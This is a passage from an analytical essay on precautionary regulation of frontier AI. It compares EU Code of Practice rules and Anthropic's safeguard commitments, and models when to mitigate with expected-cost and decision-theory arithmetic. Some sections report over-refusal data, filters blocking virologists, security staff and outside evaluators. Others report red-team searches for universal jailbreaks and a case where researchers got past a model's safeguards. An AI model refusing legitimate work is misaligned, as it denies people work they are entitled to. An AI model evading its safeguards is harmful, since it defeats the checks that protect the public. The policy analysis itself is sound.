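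The complaint applies much more strongly to the other purposes developers had for their thresholds. If every new model gets the same label, governments can't use it to detect a change, and developers can't use it to determine when safeguards that were adequate for Opus 4 have become inadequate for a successor. To determine that, a developer has to apply the rule-out standard again at the next threshold up, where the required measures are more expensive and the company has more reason to find that the model is below that threshold. EPA's reluctance to list toxic air pollutants while listing had drastic consequences suggests that developers may be reluctant to conclude that a model requires the stricter measures.

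The record so far is mixed. OpenAI accepted delays to Astra based on a few days of tests. Anthropic kept its conclusion that the model had not crossed its research threshold, then rewrote the rule. Its uncertain conclusion in September 2026 that Fable 5.1 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons raises the same problem. Under version 2.2 of its policy, the company would have had to decide whether such a conclusion was enough to rule out the capability, but the policy included no numerical standard for deciding.

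## Which safeguards count as the best available, and are they enough?

The best-available-technology version requires the best available controls once a developer has to act on an uncertain capability, but it doesn't say which controls those are. EPA filled that gap by studying the treatment systems in working factories. For AI models, the list of controls can come from the developer's own policy, its competitors' safeguards, or a general reference to the state of the art. Reading any of these as a version of Stewart's rule is an inference.

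### Lists that developers write

For models that can help people with basic training make a known weapon, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, the safeguards it activated for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The most specific requirement is that its classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for harmful content, must be at least as robust as the company's first Constitutional Classifiers from 2025.

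A named control is fairly easy to check. If Anthropic replaced its classifiers with weaker ones, test results could show that it had broken its promise. But the minimum stays at the 2025 level while models and attackers improve. Anthropic also relies on the same list for its higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of requests at that threshold, but the controls themselves won't necessarily be stronger, even though the capability is more dangerous.

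A developer that writes its own safeguard standard can also weaken it. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that the standard's security measures had to stop. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new text excluded all insiders working for a state and any other sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the biological misuse it feared would involve large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats the safeguards across a whole subject) than from theft. The argument is reasonable, but nobody outside the company had to accept it before the standard changed.

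For future capabilities, Anthropic has stopped writing lists of required controls, which it now calls "overly rigid". Instead, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make. This avoids requiring outdated controls but gives up the main practical advantage of a technology standard, which is that an inspector can check a filter more easily than an argument.

### Matching competitors

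Since February 2026, Anthropic has also tied its safeguards to those of its competitors. It promises a significant effort to match or exceed a competitor's mitigation if it has strong evidence that the mitigation is significantly better than its own at reducing the risks Anthropic prioritizes, and if it can implement the mitigation at a cost similar to or below the competitor's. It won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcome the commitment because it supports a "race to the top".

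This resembles EPA's method, which starts from what the best performers achieve. But EPA's floor for toxic air pollutants in a small industry is the average of the best five plants. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that its rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. If there were only five, an average of the best five would include the whole industry. Anthropic's commitment is more demanding, since one better competitor is enough.

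The evidence is harder to get for AI, however. EPA can collect data from plants, but Anthropic has to learn what its rivals have done, and they have good reason to keep the details from attackers.

Anthropic makes a stronger commitment for models past its threshold for automated research. If every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection and delay its own models until it does. The commitment doesn't apply if even one of these competitors can't make that argument. If five competitors each had an independent 90% chance of being able to make it, the chance that all five could would be only about 59%.

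Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors did less. Now it starts from a lower level and promises more only if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

### The state of the art in the EU Code

Recital (a) of the EU Code's safety chapter comes close to Stewart's wording. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Stewart's version has an exception for "no appreciable risk". Both set a demanding default and leave it to the developer to prove that it can do less.

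The exception in the Code is narrower. A developer that estimated the risk at one in a million might persuade a regulator that the risk was not appreciable, but would not have conclusively ruled it out. Even if a model fails at a dangerous task 3,000 times, it might still succeed at some low rate, so no finite number of tests would meet the standard if regulators read it literally. The word "often" softens the default, though, and under another recital mitigations should be proportionate to the risk.

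In the glossary of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues define "best practice" as the methods that developers of the most capable models accept as the best at a given time. They define "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Neither definition mentions cost. Neither requires a method to have worked on a large scale, which EU industrial law requires before a technique counts as available. A safeguard that only one laboratory has built might therefore count as state of the art.

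The Code's detailed measures come closer to requiring the best available tests than the best available controls. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate models, work out how harm could happen and estimate the risk. Their safety mitigations have to be "appropriate", which the glossary says they can achieve through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A developer could run the most advanced tests available and then install the same filters as its rivals, provided the filters were robust enough against attack. Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter's minimum standard goes far beyond what the industry now does.

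The Code does list controls for security, such as encrypting the model's weights and checking the backgrounds of staff. Developers may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives, much as American factories may meet a pollution limit by any method.

A reference to the state of the art also covers new methods as soon as they reach the forefront, without an amendment. The rest of the Code needs revision to stay current, and the chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. But someone must decide each time where the forefront is. Developers decide first and must be able to justify their choice to the EU's AI Office if it asks.

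| Source of the list | What raises the standard | When a developer may do less |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own policy | The developer adds or strengthens a control | When it revises the policy |
| Competitors | Strong evidence that a competitor's mitigation is significantly better | When matching it would cost the developer more than it cost the competitor |
| The state of the art | Progress at the forefront of research, governance or technology | When a less advanced method conclusively rules out the risk |

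The Code reduces the duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
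- The model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference between the models, including in their safety mitigations, would materially raise the risk.

Suppose a company has taken its largest model through the full process and then releases a smaller one with lower scores on every relevant benchmark. Under the Code, it can skip independent outside evaluations, six-monthly updates to its report and the published summary. It still needs appropriate mitigations, and if it removed the larger model's filters, the smaller model might no longer qualify for the exemption. Stewart's exception would free the company from the controls, whereas the Code mainly spares it testing and reporting. To use the Code's exemption, the company must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error when it compares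 the models.

### What the safeguards stop and what they cost

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifier system reduced the success rate of advanced jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. This is a 95% reduction, the same as EPA expected from its vinyl chloride standard in 1976. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%, although the company had found that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant.

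By January 2026 the classifiers needed much less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage system. A probe checks every conversation with a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces as it writes, and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The earlier system judged them separately and could miss harm that was visible only in the combination.

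The probe takes very little compute because it reuses computation the main model has already done. In one example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token of text, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

To test robustness, Anthropic had people look for attacks that worked across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

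| System | Computing cost, relative to the last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

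The new system's clearest gain is its lower cost. It adds about 1% to the cost of running a model. Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% of requests to 0.05%, but the last-generation system in the table refused only 0.073%, and both of the designs in between refused fewer than the new one.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. The vulnerability rate fell by almost three-quarters, but the counts were very small. If the oldest and newest systems were equally robust, the newest would still have no more than one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models. Four attacks on the last generation got answers to all eight questions, and no known attack on the newest system did, but these counts are also too small to show whether robustness improved.

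Attacks that get past the filters often make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They expected attackers to find methods that do less damage to the model's abilities.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Those refusal rates come from narrow filters on weapons-related requests. Anthropic's next class of models was so much better at hacking and biology that the company wanted broader protection. In April 2026, it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations that defend computer systems or provide critical software. It hoped to offer the same abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

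It did so on June 9 with Claude Fable 5. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. In another external test, Fable complied with none of the harmful single-message cybersecurity requests, even when testers added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

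The safeguards affect some users far more than the 5% average. At launch, Opus answered most requests related to biology and chemistry, so a virologist might rarely get an answer from Fable, while a novelist might never notice the safeguards. Anthropic tells users on its support pages to expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity work. The safeguards also hinder outside evaluation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organizations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus.

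Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

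The best available filter had therefore changed within three weeks. The EPA must review its technology standards for toxic air pollutants at least every eight years. Even the two-year cycle that the EU chairs suggested would be far too slow for a rule that named a particular classifier.

### When the best available is not enough

Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. It tries to make jailbreaking take so much time and effort that it can catch attackers before they do much harm. Catching them early matters because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently had the first classifiers' 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing the account after five attempts would reduce that chance to about 20%, although a determined attacker could open another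 account.

Among the best available safeguards, those protecting model weights fall furthest short of sufficient. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the classifiers, which are separate systems, and can retrain it to comply with requests it used to refuse. The developer can't update or recall the copy.

RAND, a research organization, ranks the security of model weights on five levels according to the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

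| Security level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state agencies, in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The same agencies, when the target is a top priority |

The EU Code requires developers to plan for insiders and for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. This requirement is roughly equivalent to SL3. Developers must plan for attacks by state agencies only if they expect such attacks.

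Anthropic thinks the industry will probably need something close to SL4 for models that reach its thresholds for novel weapons or automated research. It recommends this level of security to all frontier developers but doesn't promise to meet it alone, so it could reach either threshold without that protection. For automated research, it does promise ambitious research projects on security. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's 2026 policy, has said that higher levels such as SL5 aren't currently possible.

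If SL5 is impossible, a developer could install the best security in the world, comply fully with the best-available-technology version, and still lose its model to a state that made the theft a priority. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose filters remove 95% of the risk from misuse, and there is a 10% chance that someone steals the weights and publishes them, which brings back all the risk. The expected remaining risk, as a share of the original, is:

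0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

Filters twice as good would reduce this only to about 12.3%, while halving the chance of theft would reduce it to about 9.8%. Even excellent filters do little to lower the total risk when most of it comes from theft of the weights.

SL4 raises a different problem, because it may be possible but expensive. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop to build strong protections and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a serious argument against acting alone, but a weak one against an industry-wide technology standard. EPA asks what an industry can afford, and when every company has to pay, none is put at a disadvantage. Williams and Freund similarly write that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

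Stewart's best-available-technology version doesn't specify what happens if the best controls leave too much risk. The prohibitory version would ban the activity. Measure 4.2 of the EU Code adds a sufficiency test, which allows a developer to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the developer must act, for example by restricting the model, withdrawing it or adding mitigations, and then reassess the risks. American law on toxic air pollutants has the same two parts, a technology standard followed by a review of the remaining risk.

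Anthropic implied a similar test in its earlier policy by suggesting it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It dropped that language in 2026. Williams and Freund think this change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they prefer openness about the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if its marginal risk (what it adds to the risk from other available models and tools) is small. Readers may therefore learn that the best available safeguards are not enough, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to pause.

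### Does the rule encourage better safeguards?

Ackerman and Stewart complained that technology rules give companies little reason to invent better controls. Fable 5 seems to be a counterexample. Anthropic had a powerful model that it would not sell widely until it had better safeguards, and in the month before the launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them.

The incentive, however, came from Anthropic's own requirement that the safeguards be strong enough. A rule that required only the best available controls would have let the company release Mythos Preview to everyone in April, with whatever filters it had then. A developer has more reason to invent better controls when the existing ones aren't good enough for release than when it only has to match the best of them.

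Developers also save money by making safeguards cheaper and gain customers by refusing fewer harmless requests, with or without a rule. These incentives encourage cheap, unobtrusive safeguards more than expensive ones such as SL4 security, which customers don't notice.

The Code tries to reward invention in recital (f), which says that if a developer shows that a more efficient method gives equal or better safety, others should recognise the advance and consider adopting it. The inventor gets credit but no payment, and may have to meet a higher standard next time. Anthropic's matching commitment is more useful to competitors. If a rival adopts a better safeguard that adds 10% to its costs, and it would cost Anthropic about the same, Anthropic has promised a serious effort to follow. The rival would then be at less of a disadvantage for going first. The effect would be much larger if every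 frontier developer made the same promise.

### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many of the best controls are no longer available. Users can run the model without classifiers, and the developer can't close their accounts or send them a fix. Before publication, the developer can still remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or delay the release. But users can undo some of that training by training the model further. The Code requires mitigations to withstand such attacks, taking into account how the developer releases the model.

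The requirements of a best-available-technology rule would therefore depend on which models regulators compared. If they compared open models only with other open models, a developer could satisfy the rule with much weaker protection by choosing to publish the weights. If they compared all frontier models, the best available controls would include classifiers on the developer's own servers, and the rule would in effect forbid publishing the weights of any model that triggered it. EPA makes a similar choice when it groups factories by industry, but a paper mill can't move to a more lenient group by changing how it distributes its product.

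One developer's open release can also reduce what others have to do. The Code exempts a model from its security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense in terms of marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But if a company publishes a dangerous model, the exemption covers every weaker model, even though the total risk has risen. The Code doesn't specify how to compare two models when one is weaker overall but stronger in virology.

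The same problem could affect how developers judge jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The first proposed criterion is how much more a jailbreak lets the user do than existing tools, including weaker AI models. As freely available models improve, the same jailbreak will get a lower score.

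## Is it rational to act on uncertainty alone?

Under the best-available-technology version, a developer may have to pay for safeguards against a capability that its model doesn't have. In the abstract of the chapter that set out the four versions, Stewart wrote that "uncertainty as such does not justify regulatory precaution". He thought regulators should instead consider how averse society is to risks of large harm, and how valuable it would be to learn more before letting a risky activity proceed. Either consideration can give regulators a reason to act early, beyond the uncertainty itself.

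### Controls create risks too

Sunstein argued that strong precaution, applied consistently, forbids every option, including doing nothing. Long drug trials protect patients from unsafe medicines but keep effective ones from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. A proposal to cut the American limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10 would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between five and 112 lives. The head of the EPA worried that the expense would close some local water systems and leave people with private wells, which can contain far more arsenic. A rule against any policy that carries a plausible risk of death would therefore forbid both the strict limit and the lax one.

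AI safeguards raise the same difficulty. A filter that blocks attack code can also stop a hospital's security staff from testing their own network, and some of the users it refuses will switch to a model without filters. Sunstein thought people miss such effects because they focus on one hazard at a time and mind losses more than forgone gains. Everyone would hear about a pandemic that a model helped someone start, but probably nobody would know if a vaccine came a year late because a model wouldn't answer a virologist.

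*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) is the main legal defence of burden-shifting. Sachs calls the charge of paralysis hyperbole. American drug companies already have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and the system functions. Sachs would shift the burden of proof only for serious threats, and would let legislators decide what the proponent has to prove. This answers the complaint that the principle gives no direction, because a legislature can choose which risk comes first. It doesn't remove the harm caused by delay, however, and Sunstein also uses drug approval, as an example of precaution that can kill people.

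Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, offers a test for when a precaution defeats itself. Critics say that weak versions of the principle are trivial and strong ones incoherent. A common reply is to require a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies, but Steel points out that the evidence that the precaution itself causes harm may meet the same minimum. He adds the conditions of consistency, which requires that the rule used to justify a precaution not also forbid it, and efficiency, which requires choosing the cheapest precaution that is consistent in this sense.

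Suppose the rule is that a credible threat of catastrophe calls for a remedy. Filters pass the consistency test fairly easily, since they do some harm but are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A ban on frontier models might not pass, because one can credibly argue that it would put less careful developers ahead. Steel's argument therefore supports the best-available-technology version better than the prohibitory one. But it doesn't support requiring the best technology, because under Steel's efficiency condition, a developer that has set a safety target should install the cheapest controls that meet it.

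### A trigger based on expected cost

The usual alternative to strong precaution is to compare the loss a measure would prevent with what it costs. Applied to AI, which is an inference that neither Stewart nor Sunstein made, the rule is to mitigate when:

p × L × r > C

Here p is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, L is the expected yearly loss if it does, r is the share of that loss the mitigation would prevent, and C is the yearly cost of the mitigation.

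Take an invented case in which a model with the capability would create a 1% chance each year of a harm costing $1 trillion. Then L is $10 billion. If filters would prevent half the loss and cost $200 million a year, the trigger is:

p = C ÷ (L × r) = $0.2 billion ÷ ($10 billion × 0.5) = 4%

A developer that thought there was a 5% chance that its model had the capability should install the filters, even though the model would probably turn out to be harmless. A developer that put the chance at 3% shouldn't. The result depends heavily on the inputs:

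| Change to the example | Trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| The yearly chance of the harm is 0.1% instead of 1% | 40% |
| Society counts large losses double | 2% |
| Attackers switch to other models, so r is 0.1 | 20% |
| Blocked work costs users another $300 million a year | 10% |
| A simpler filter that is just as effective costs $20 million | 0.4% |

Stewart's aversion to large harms fits into the formula as a heavier weight on L. Sunstein observes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's expected loss is $19.80. Sunstein's objection also fits, because the harm a control does belongs in C, and attackers who switch to another model reduce r.

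Nobody has good values for p and L. The nearest thing is a survey of 272 experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. If organizations and governments carried on as usual, the experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years at 21.5% on average. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Spread evenly, that is about 4.7% a year:

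1 − (1 − 0.215)<sup>1/5</sup> ≈ 0.047

At $100 billion per catastrophe, the expected loss is $4.7 billion a year, so a measure that halved it would be worth up to about $2.4 billion. This estimate already allows for the possibility that the capabilities never appear, so it replaces p × L. But it covers every developer's systems. For one developer's $200 million filters to be worth their cost, its own model would have to account for at least 8.5% of the expected loss, and the survey didn't cover individual models. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarize beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies.

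### What a better test is worth

The formula assumes that the developer must decide with what it knows now. Suppose it puts p at 10%, above the 4% trigger. Installing the filters at once costs $200 million a year, while going without them means an expected preventable loss of 10% × $5 billion = $500 million. (The half of the loss that filters can't prevent is the same either way.) If the developer could first run a perfect test, it would need the filters only one time in ten, for an expected cost of $20 million. The test is therefore worth up to $180 million.

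The test would be worth even more at the trigger, p = 4%, where the developer is least sure what to do. Perfect knowledge would save $192 million there. At 2%, filters aren't justified, but the test would still be worth $96 million. This supports Sunstein's suggestion that weak evidence should prompt more research before controls.

The result has to arrive in time, though. If the test took longer than about four and a half months, a developer that released the model without filters while it waited would do worse over a single year than one that installed them without testing. Anthropic's laboratory trial in biology took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

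The developer can also mitigate while it tests. With a three-month test, the expected costs over the year are:

- Filters all year, no test: $200 million
- No filters until the result: (¼ × $500 million) + (¾ × $20 million) = $140 million
- Filters until the result: (¼ × $200 million) + (¾ × $20 million) = $65 million

The prospect of learning more is therefore a poor reason to delay a mitigation that the developer can later remove. Anthropic took roughly this approach with Claude Opus 4, applying safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. The developer avoids the lasting burden of unneeded safeguards only if it removes them when a test clears the model, and developers have found removing them hard to do.

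Some mitigations also produce evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by the economist Alan Randall to demand less evidence before using a remedy that is likely to reveal more about the threat. A limited release with close monitoring would qualify, because the developer would see what people try to do with the model and learn much more than it would from a ban.

### Balancing two kinds of error

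Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, treats precaution about AI as a choice between the consequences of two errors. A regulator can restrict a harmless innovation or allow a harmful one. The model comes from signal detection theory, which deals with how to set a cutoff when a test is imperfect, as all real tests are.

In the notation used above, Kaivanto's condition is to mitigate when a test result is at least this many times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a harmless one:

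((1 − p) ÷ p) × (C ÷ (L × r − C))

The first part is the odds, before the test, that the model is harmless. The second is the cost of a needless mitigation divided by the net cost of a missed one. With p at 10%, the product is 9 × (0.2 ÷ 4.8) = 0.375. A developer should therefore mitigate even after a mildly reassuring result. To go without filters, it would need a result at least 1 ÷ 0.375 ≈ 2.7 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, which is enough to lower p from 10% to 4%.

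How often a test gives such a result depends on how well it separates the two kinds of model. Kaivanto measures this by the distance between their average scores, in standard deviations. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff gives these results in the example:

| Distance between average scores | Harmless models that get filters | Dangerous models that don't | Yearly value of the test |
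|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Practically all | Practically none | About $0 |
| 1 | 68% | 7% | $23 million |
| 2 | 31% | 7% | $92 million |
| 3 | 12% | 3% | $142 million |

In the first row, the test is so weak that hardly any result could change the decision. Kaivanto calls this the red-light case, in which a regulator should intervene without waiting for better science. When results can change the decision, the light is amber and the regulator should wait and monitor. If the filters cost $1 billion a year instead of $200 million, the light would be green, and the developer would release the model without them whatever it scored on the same weak test.

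This partly supports Stewart, because poor evidence doesn't in itself favour caution. The decision then depends on the costs and the developer's prior estimate, which favour acting when a filter is cheap and the possible loss is enormous. Kaivanto adds that people who distrust the tests will behave as if the distance were zero. Those who fear lost innovation will then want no restrictions, those who fear catastrophe will want a halt, and no test result will persuade either group.

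The same method also gives a reason for choosing one margin over another. The margin-of-safety version lacks one, and the toxicologist's usual factor of 100 is mainly a convention. Suppose dangerous models typically test at a 40-hour time horizon and harmless ones at 18 hours. If measurement error is about as large as METR's was for models with horizons of a few hours, the averages are two standard deviations apart. With the costs above and p at 10%, the best cutoff is about 22 hours, a margin of 1.8. The margin grows with the stakes. If the possible loss were ten times as large, the cutoff would fall to about 14 hours, a margin of 2.9. Neither figure allows for the elicitation gap or for growth between tests.

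Under Kaivanto's approach, the costs of error depend on the safeguard, so developers cannot decide when to use a safeguard without first choosing one. If a $20 million filter and a $2 billion security programme each prevented half the loss, the filter's trigger would be 0.4% and the programme's 40%. If a framework sets one threshold for a whole package of safeguards, the cheap ones will usually start too late or the expensive ones too early.

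### Models with no single use

Kaivanto favours regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product for a limited time and on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision. The small scale limits the damage while the companies and the regulator learn. But Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit particular applications of general-purpose models, not the models themselves.

The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about precaution as a whole. It argues that risk management derived from the precautionary principle was designed for older "big data" systems and is poorly suited to models like ChatGPT and Claude, and it recommends regulating specific applications case by case.

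That is sensible advice where the harm depends on the setting. A model that gives bad medical advice is more dangerous in a clinic than in a video game, and a health regulator can regulate its use in the clinic. The advice helps much less with dangerous capabilities. Someone who uses a model to design a pathogen isn't operating a licensed application, and the company that runs the model is usually the first party able to refuse the request. A regulator of applications also can't protect the weights from theft. The institute's argument does show why p × L is hard to estimate for a general-purpose model, since the developer has to guess what hundreds of millions of people might attempt, whereas a drug company tests one medicine for a few conditions.

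### When nobody knows the probability

Defenders of precaution reply that expected-cost calculations need probabilities that nobody has. One rule that does without them is maximin, which tells people to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Maximin can be absurdly cautious, so the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits it to cases that meet four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

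- Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimates are very insecure.
- The people deciding care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Sunstein later accepted something close to this. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he allowed that regulators might use maximin against catastrophes to which they can't assign probabilities, provided they also consider what the precaution costs and the risks it creates.

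Maximin gives a surprising result for AI filters, which make a catastrophe less likely but don't rule it out. Suppose a developer can release a model with or without filters, or withhold it and lose $50 billion in benefits. The table shows the cost of each choice in billions of dollars, without using probabilities. Regret is how much more a choice costs than the best choice would have cost in the same circumstances.

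| Choice | Model is harmless | Dangerous, filters work | Dangerous, filters fail | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without filters | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999.8 |
| Release with filters | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1,000.2 | 1,000.2 | 950.2 |
| Withhold | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Under maximin, the developer should withhold the model. If that isn't an option, the developer should release it *without* filters, because in the worst case the filters fail and the developer has also paid for them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson reached a similar conclusion about a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but it would harm land animals and might do no good, so he considered leaving the lake alone the precautionary choice.

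Minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, does favour filters over no filters. Chisholm and Clarke defended it in 1993 as a reading of the precautionary principle, partly because it gives some weight to lost benefits. But once withholding is an option, minimax regret favours withholding too. Both rules ignore probability, and both support prohibition if the loss from the possible catastrophe is more than about twice the loss from the ban.

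Gardiner's conditions prevent that conclusion in most AI cases, but they also mean that the rule rarely applies. The second condition usually fails because people care a great deal about the benefits of a general-purpose model. Steel's broader criticism is that the conditions describe decisions so easy that many other rules would lead to the same choice as maximin. When the conditions don't hold, a regulator can't use the "core" case to decide which rule to follow.

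The reply from ignorance is more useful in a milder form. In *Uncertainty*, Farber (2012) looks for mathematical tools between risk assessment and the precautionary principle that don't require precise probabilities. For example, a developer might know only that p is between 1% and 20%, a range that includes the 4% trigger. If p is 1%, installing filters wastes $150 million a year. If it is 20%, going without them costs an extra $800 million, so installing filters risks the smaller loss.

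This calculation also doesn't support a ban. Even at a 20% probability, releasing the model with filters has an expected yearly cost of $1.2 billion, far less than the $50 billion cost of withholding it. A rough upper limit on the probability is enough to make the best-available-technology version more reasonable than the prohibitory one. Without any upper limit, the argument favors the prohibitory version.

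### Losses that are irreversible or unlimited

Kaivanto draws on two economic arguments for caution about irreversible decisions. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness when people might later learn that it was worth more intact. Development can't be undone, so there is value in keeping the choice open by waiting. In 2000 Christian Gollier and colleagues studied harms that build up over time. They found that, under certain assumptions about people's attitudes to risk, greater scientific uncertainty justifies stricter limits early on. This finding comes closest to contradicting Stewart, but the uncertainty matters because people expect to learn more and can't undo the damage done in the meantime.

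Publishing a model's weights is the clearest AI example. Suppose p is 3%, just below the trigger, and that a perfect test will be ready in a year. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can do without filters for the first year and add them if the test finds the capability. Over five years, its expected preventable losses and filter costs are:

$150 million + (4 × 3% × $200 million) = $174 million

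If the developer publishes the weights, it can't add the filters later, and the expected loss is $150 million a year, or $750 million in total. Publication would be justified only if its additional benefits were worth at least $576 million. So a developer needs a wider margin of safety before an irreversible step than before a release it can still correct. The argument gives much less support to permanent controls on a hosted model, because the developer can reverse its decision later.

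Some people think that certain losses, such as human extinction, are infinitely bad. If L is infinite, any p above zero exceeds the trigger, however much the mitigation costs. But filters that prevent half of an infinite loss still leave an infinite loss, so only prohibition would be enough. If a ban also had any chance of causing the same catastrophe, for instance by leaving the technology to a reckless state, its expected loss would be infinite too, and every option would be ruled out, which is the paralysis Sunstein describes.

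Kaivanto insists on finite costs for a related reason. Standard decision theory assumes that people will accept a small enough probability of a terrible outcome in exchange for a worthwhile benefit, as they do when they drive to work. Refusing to risk an outcome at any probability, however small, violates this assumption. A very large but finite L can still justify very cautious triggers. If L were $1 trillion a year instead of $10 billion, the 4% trigger would fall to 0.04%.

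### Estimates that suit the developer

The formula is weak in practice because the company with the most to gain from a release usually supplies the numbers. Lowering the estimated yearly chance of harm from 1% to 0.1% moves the trigger from 4% to 40%, and no outsider could prove either estimate wrong. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, reports that risk assessments of energy, chemicals and genetic modification often vary radically with their assumptions, even among equally authoritative studies. He thinks regulators are most likely to adopt the assumptions of established interests. For Stirling, precaution means examining a wider range of options and claimed benefits before choosing a direction, and it needn't involve a ban.

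A fixed margin gives a developer fewer numbers to adjust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the toxicologist's factor of 100 as a precautionary default, an assumption that regulators keep until better information replaces it. The default is useful even if it is inaccurate, because a company that dislikes it has to produce data. This is the best defence of the margin-of-safety version, but it works only if someone other than the developer sets the default or the developer commits to it before it has a model to release.

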